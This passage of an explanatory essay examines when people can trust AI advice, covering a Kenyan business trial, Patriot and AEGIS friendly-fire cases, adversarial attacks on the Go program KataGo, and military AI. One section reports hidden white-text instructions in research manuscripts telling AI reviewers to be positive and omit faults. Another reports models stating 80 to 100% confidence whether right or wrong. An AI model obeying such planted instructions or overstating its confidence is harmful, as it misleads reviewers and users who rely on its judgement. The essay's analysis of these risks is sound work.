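Even if the choice of advice is the cause, it may not reflect judgement. Past profits also depend on savings, location and luck. An owner with no savings may recognise that a new product is the best suggestion but can afford only to cut prices. Researchers could separate judgement from resources by giving some owners money to carry out the advice and others help in choosing it. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that there is some evidence that human coaches help to fill the gap.

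The assistant's effect was not detectably different for the 36% of owners who already used ChatGPT at least once a week, so the weaker owners' problem was probably not a lack of skill in using a chatbot.

### A milk seller and a food stall

Two conversations the researchers published show what choosing advice involves. A milk seller from the weaker group had raised his prices after his supplier did, and lost customers. He later asked what else he could sell. The assistant suggested tea, cereal, bread, honey and other dairy products, and he chose the dairy products. He later wrote that he had found no reliable supplier and that customers didn't like the new products, but he didn't know why. The assistant suggested surveys, free samples and smaller packs. He wrote again to say that yoghurt hadn't worked and to ask what to add. The assistant first suggested making cheese.

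One owner in the stronger group, who ran a food stall beside a minibus terminus, asked how to beat the stalls next door. The assistant recommended unusual dishes, a loyalty scheme and community events. The owner replied that unusual dishes would cost more to make, which might drive away customers on low incomes, and that community events could be expensive. The assistant then suggested cheap local ingredients, smaller portions and paper punch cards.

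The second owner used context to reject parts of the advice, which improved the next answer. Two conversations are too few to show that this was typical of stronger owners. In both, the assistant had no information about the business except what the owner typed, and it answered the opening question with a list, although it had been instructed to start by learning about the business.

### Why fluent advice is hard to check

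A detailed plan from a human adviser is some evidence that the adviser has studied the business, but a language model can write an equally detailed plan without any information about the shop. In the clothing case, graders gave higher scores to the written recommendations of consultants who had GPT-4, even when those consultants chose the wrong brand. A chief executive who judged the advice by how well it was written would have trusted the wrong consultants.

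Someone who can't judge advice by reading it can try it and see. This works poorly in a small business because sales rise and fall for many other reasons. Suppose a shop's weekly profit varies by chance with a standard deviation of 30%, and the owner compares the average for n weeks before a change with the average for n weeks after it. For the difference d to be twice its standard error, the owner needs

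n = 2 × (2 × 30% / d)².

| True effect of the change | Weeks needed before and after |
|---|---|
| 20% | 18 |
| 10% | 72 |
| 5% | 288 |

An owner who makes several changes at once, as many did, can't tell which one worked, no matter how long they wait. Other differences between the weeks, such as a school holiday or a new competitor, would also spoil the comparison. The trial could detect a loss of nearly 10% within about two months only because it had hundreds of businesses and a control group. A single owner following the same advice would have had little chance of noticing the harm.

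By Kahneman and Klein's standard, these are poor conditions for learning when to trust an adviser. Warnings don't make up for these conditions. The researchers warned the Kenyan owners that the assistant might give wrong or unhelpful advice and told them to think carefully about what to follow, but the weaker businesses still lost money.

### Newer models and the moving boundary

Both experiments used GPT-4, which is several generations old. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews how far the boundary has moved since. In late 2023, the best model correctly answered 39% of a set of graduate-level science questions. People with doctorates in the subject scored 65%, and models passed that score within about a year.

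A benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025 is closer to consultants' work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, each requiring a piece of work such as a report. They then graded the results without knowing who had produced them. They rated the best model's work at least as good as a human expert's on just under half of the tasks, roughly three times the share for models a year older. Models have improved since. OpenAI's own products were among those tested, and the graders sometimes disagreed.

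A current model might well notice the crucial details in the clothing company's interviews, in which case the same task would now show a benefit instead of a 19-point loss. Newer models may change the Kenyan result less. A better model would give better general advice and might ask more questions before answering, but it still wouldn't know why the milk seller's customers disliked the yoghurt.

These benchmarks test the model alone, so they show that the boundary has moved but not whether users can tell where it is. Margondai and colleagues give reasons to doubt that it has become much easier to locate. When researchers in 2024 asked language models how confident they were, the models mostly answered between 80% and 100%, whether or not they were right. One likely reason is that common training and testing methods reward a confident guess over an admission of not knowing. In the experiment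 by Li and Steyvers, such confidence did not help people decide which answers to trust. Newer models may be better at matching their stated confidence to their accuracy, but higher benchmark scores don't show that they are.

Experience also goes out of date as the boundary moves. A consultant who learned in 2023 that GPT-4 overlooked clues in interviews might now under-rely on a newer model by rejecting its correct answers. A consultant who has seen a newer model handle 20 such cases well may stop reading the interviews and so miss an error in the next case.

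## Air defence and other decisions with an opponent

A user's experience with an AI can go out of date when a company releases a new model, or when conditions change by themselves, as in the forecasting examples. It can also go out of date because someone has studied the AI in order to beat it.

Suppose there are 20 ways to forge a cheque. A bank's AI spots 19 of them and always misses one. A clerk spots 16 and always misses four. The bank stops a cheque if either spots the forgery.

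| Who checks the cheques | Forgeries caught if forgers choose methods at random | Forgeries caught once forgers know what gets through |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 95% | 0% |
| Clerk alone | 80% | 0% |
| Both, and they never miss the same method | 100% | 100% |
| Both, and there is one method that both miss | 95% | 0% |

The bank can measure only the middle column from past cases, and those figures become unreliable once a forger finds the gap. The errors also do more harm, because a forger who knows which method works will use it for the largest cheques. The forger can also target the clerk, perhaps by posing as the branch manager on the phone or by setting off so many false alarms that the clerk stops checking.

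When a decision has an opponent, even a rare case that fools both the human and the AI matters, because the opponent may find it and exploit it. A human who doesn't share the AI's blind spot is therefore more valuable than usual, but only if they examine every case. A clerk who looks only at the cheques the AI flags, as people with automation bias tended to do in the cockpit simulators, will miss whatever the AI misses.

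### Two allied aircraft in 2003

Patriot is a US Army air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and launches missiles to intercept them. An operator has to approve each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless someone stops it.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries misidentified and shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. The enemy had not deceived anyone, but the cases are still useful evidence because the expectation of an enemy attack shaped how the system worked and how its crews used it.

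The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming directly towards them. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

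The crew had very little information that could have contradicted the system:

- The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered many types from around the world. They were so broad that a Tornado descending to land met them.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit display did not show.
- The battery could also have queried the aircraft with a simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes.
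- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew's only contact with headquarters was by radio through a neighbouring battery.

The inquiry concluded that all of these contributed, along with the rules for opening fire, the aircraft's route and the crew's training. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

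US Central Command's own investigation found that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This is compatible with the British inquiry, which mainly criticised those procedures and rules.

### Two accounts of the second shooting

On 2 April, a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's conclusions. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery made it too. Each report made the other operators more confident, and the command centre ordered two launches.

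On this account, the operators made much the same error as the radiologists who treated an AI's reading of an X-ray as separate evidence. Two Patriot batteries tracking the same jet don't provide independent evidence that it is a missile if the same cause would lead both to misclassify it.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, gives a different account in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He writes that radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. After the Tornado incident, commanders had kept the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. When the false track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so one fired as soon as its launcher was ready. While searching for a ballistic missile, the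 interceptor found the F/A-18.

The accounts disagree about whether anyone intended to fire. The second look was a safeguard that put a human decision into the process. If Hawley is right, it failed because the officer either did not know or forgot what the order would do, so he did not realise he was making that decision.

### What preparing for an attack contributed

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, letting a missile through would be so bad that almost any number of false alarms would be acceptable, and few friendly aircraft would be at that height. Patriot works much lower, where the sky may be full of friendly aircraft. Hawley writes that the Army's original guidance was not to use automatic mode, but that apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 made the Army overconfident.

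The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in Iraq. It concluded that running the system largely automatically and training operators to trust the software suited a heavy missile attack. In the war, however, Patriot engaged ballistic missiles nine times, while coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights.

As with the alarm for rare engine fires, the error rate was low, but mistakes made up a large share of engagements. Two aircraft were wrongly engaged in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,500, but they accounted for 18% of the 11 engagements. If there had been 900 real missiles and the same two mistakes, the share would have been 0.2%, and trusting the system would have been far safer.

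These are counts of engagements, not of everything the system misclassified. Several batteries could also track the same flight, so the figure of one in 20,500 does not measure how often the software was wrong.

Hawley and later researchers describe the crews' behaviour as automation bias. That seems a fair description of their training, but it is less clear that the crew that shot down the Tornado gave the system's advice too much weight given what they could see. If nine of 11 engagements were correct, and a crew believed that a real missile would kill them, firing could be a reasonable choice. Warnings about anti-radiation missiles may have been much less reliable than that, since the criteria were so broad, but the crew had no way of knowing. Better communications would have given them a reason to override the system, whereas general scepticism would also have made them slower to fire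 at real missiles.

The board did count the defence against missiles as a substantial success. Eight of the nine interceptions clearly worked and the ninth probably did, and no Iraqi missile aimed at areas Patriot was defending did any damage. Nobody measured how well operators would have done without the software. Hawley believes ballistic missile engagements are too fast and complex for people to control each step, so unaided operators would probably have done much worse against missiles, though they might have spared the aircraft.

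After the second shooting, the US Air Force required its own approval for every Patriot launch. This protected friendly aircraft, but Hawley argues that there is often too little time to get approval when a ballistic missile is approaching. No more missiles came, so the rule was never tested in that situation. The Army also changed its training to include cases like those of 2003 and taught operators how to question the system's classifications. Similar errors still occurred in later operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

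### AEGIS and human-led decisions

The US Navy's AEGIS system does much the same job for ships and can also fire without human approval. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares how the two services used their systems.

| | Army's Patriot in 2003 | Navy's AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
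| Preferred way of working | Automatic mode by default | Sailors make the decisions |
| Identifying an aircraft | Mostly left to the software | Several qualified sailors take part, even when the system is in an autonomous mode |
| Message of the training | Trust the system | Parts of the system may fail |

The Navy's approach did not prevent mistakes either. In 1988, during the Iran-Iraq war, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing. The crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time and had warnings of an attack, did not take in this information and reported a descending military aircraft.

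In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Both crews survived. The Houthis, a Yemeni armed group, had fired drones and missiles at the Navy's ships that night, and the Gettysburg's crew mistook the returning jets for anti-ship missiles. Again, the error happened during an attack, with no sign of deliberate deception.

The Navy published its investigation a year later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the IFF and the network that shared aircraft positions had been failing for weeks. The crew wrongly believed both were working, and the system labelled the jets "unknown". The officer on watch aboard the carrier gave no order to stop until almost five minutes after the first report of the shooting.

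According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the IFF problem affected other ships too, and the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting faults in AEGIS. The investigators still judged the captain's decision wrong given the information he had. They also found that the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier's group. In its summary in *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command blames a lack of joint training and of crew members willing to challenge the decision forcefully.

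Three different failures led to similar results. The crew that shot down the Tornado accepted wrong information from its system, the Vincennes crew disregarded correct information, and the Gettysburg crew relied on equipment it didn't know was broken. These cases don't show which doctrine is safer, because the ships and batteries faced different threats and there is no count of the decisions each service got right. Friendly fire is also not limited to automated systems. According to NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles*, a Kuwaiti pilot shot down three US jets during Iranian attacks in March 2026. The article mentions no role for AI.

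### Beating a superhuman Go program

Nobody was trying to exploit the software in those cases. Experiments with the board game Go show what can happen when someone does.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human player. They had it play KataGo repeatedly and rewarded it for winning. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

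It did this by drawing KataGo into forming a ring of stones that KataGo treated as safe, and then capturing the whole ring, even though amateurs could beat it easily. People could learn the trick as well. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked with the researchers, won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo without a computer's help during play.

In a follow-up, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), some of the same researchers tested three defences and trained new attackers against each.

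| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from the known attack | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training against new attacks | 81% |
| A different kind of neural network | 78% |

The defences worked better against the attacks they were designed for than against new ones. An attacker needs to find only one weakness that the defender has not removed.

The experiments tested the AI alone, not a human player with KataGo's advice. Such a player might notice the threatened ring, but one who didn't already know the trick would have to distrust a program that is almost always right, just when it is confidently wrong. That moment is easier to recognise in Go than in most decisions, because the whole board is visible and the rules never change.

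*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that a military system's vulnerability to an opponent is a design problem that operators cannot fix once the system is in use. It recommends that developers disclose such weaknesses before the military awards a contract. The Go results support testing with trained attackers, but they also suggest that developers may find a weakness and be unable to remove it.

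### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

An attacker may not need to train anything if the AI reads text that the attacker wrote. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions in 17 research manuscripts from 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions told any AI reviewing the paper to be positive or not to mention its faults. They were in white or extremely small type, so a person reading the page would probably not see them but a language model given the file would.

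A reviewer who asks a model to summarise a paper's strengths and weaknesses could then receive advice that the author has influenced. The advice would err in the author's favour, and it might read just like any other review. One defence is to remove hidden text before the paper is given to the model. Another is for the reviewer to read the paper and form an opinion before consulting the model.

Some authors apologised or said they would withdraw their papers. One defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by leaving the work to AI. Nikkei's investigation found the instructions but did not establish that they had changed any decision to accept a paper. How often they would work depends on the model and how much the reviewer relies on it.

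Here the human and the AI have different blind spots, as in the third row of the cheque example. The instructions can deceive a model but don't affect someone who reads only the visible page, so the attack depends on the reviewer not reading the page themselves.

### AI in military decisions and targeting

CSET's 2025 report *AI for Military Decision-Making*, by Emelia Probasco, Helen Toner and colleagues, considers systems that help commanders understand a situation and decide faster. It describes real benefits but recommends that armed forces define the situations in which staff may use a system, train them in its limits, and watch for biased data and over-reliance. This advice is sensible, but an opponent has an incentive to create situations outside the defined ones. The report is a policy analysis and does not measure whether commanders make better decisions with AI.

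Public evidence about targeting is much weaker than the evidence about Patriot, where official inquiries reconstructed individual decisions. In an investigation published in February 2025, the Associated Press found that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology had risen steeply after the Hamas attack of October 2023. The military used AI to search and translate large volumes of intercepted communications, among other things.

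Whether this caused wrongful strikes is a separate question. An Israeli intelligence officer told the reporters that a machine translation had rendered an Arabic word for "payment" as its other meaning, the grip of a grenade launcher. The person checking the translation missed the error at first, and the officer happened to notice it. This is one person's account of an error that someone caught. The military said that its analysts examine targets independently and that senior officers take part.

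The investigation also reported that an AI's contribution to a mistake is hard to identify because analysts combine its output with other intelligence. When a strike hits the wrong person, the error may have come from an informant, the AI or the officer who approved the strike. Armed forces rarely publish any of the information researchers would need to measure whether the assistance helps: what the AI recommended, what the analyst would have decided without it and who the target really was.

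### When AI helps against an opponent

Patriot's interceptions of Iraqi missiles are one case of a machine helping people against an enemy. Computer security is another. An attacker may leave a few traces among millions of ordinary events, far more than any team can read, and that volume is a strong reason to use AI.

In 2016, Kalyan Veeramachaneni and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a security company described AI², a system they tested on 3.6 billion lines of activity records. The software picked out the most unusual events and showed them to a human analyst, who labelled them as attacks or harmless. It learned from those labels and made a better selection the next time. The system detected about 85% of attacks, roughly three times as many as software that looked for unusual events without an analyst's labels, and produced about a fifth as many false alarms.

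This is a large gain over the software alone. The test had no group of analysts working without the software, so it did not measure augmentation, though nobody could have read billions of lines by hand. The attacks were also already in the records, so the attackers could not study AI² and change their methods. The 85% is therefore like the middle column of the cheque example.

Still, unlike KataGo during a game, the system can learn to recognise a new kind of attack once an analyst has labelled it. A bank or security team faces thousands of attempts and may lose little to the first few that succeed. If the system learns faster than its opponents do, it can go on helping even though no version stays reliable for long. Such learning may help an air defence crew less, because the crew may face a new kind of attack only once.

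### Few tests with an opponent who adapts

Very few controlled experiments have tested people with AI advice against an opponent who changes tactics in response. For example, Cabrera and colleagues used fake hotel reviews written before their experiment began. Without a comparison between a fixed opponent and an adaptive one, nobody can say how much adaptation reduces the benefit of AI advice.

Research on national security has mostly studied trust in AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a hypothetical aircraft-identification task with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly reluctant to use its advice. Those with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If the same holds for soldiers, a short introduction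 to AI could make over-reliance worse, although the experiment did not include an opponent trying to make participants fail.

A more direct test would randomly assign security analysts to work with or without an AI and pay a separate team to get past them. The attackers would have several rounds to learn and would also attack the AI alone. The first round would show how much the AI helps against an opponent who does not know it, and later rounds would show how much of that benefit remains as the attackers learn.

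Until someone runs such tests, the firmest prediction is that an AI's record against opponents who have not studied it can greatly overstate its accuracy against those who have. The Go experiments show this clearly, but only for one game. It is well established that stress and haste can prevent people from correcting a machine, or from believing it when it is right, but that evidence comes from accidents in which no opponent was manipulating the system.

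An opponent's presence alone does not predict that AI assistance will make decisions worse. Assistance should help when attacks are frequent and people discover mistakes quickly and keep checking some cases that the AI does not flag. It is most dangerous when a single undetected attack can do great harm and the person sees the situation only through the system that the opponent is trying to fool.
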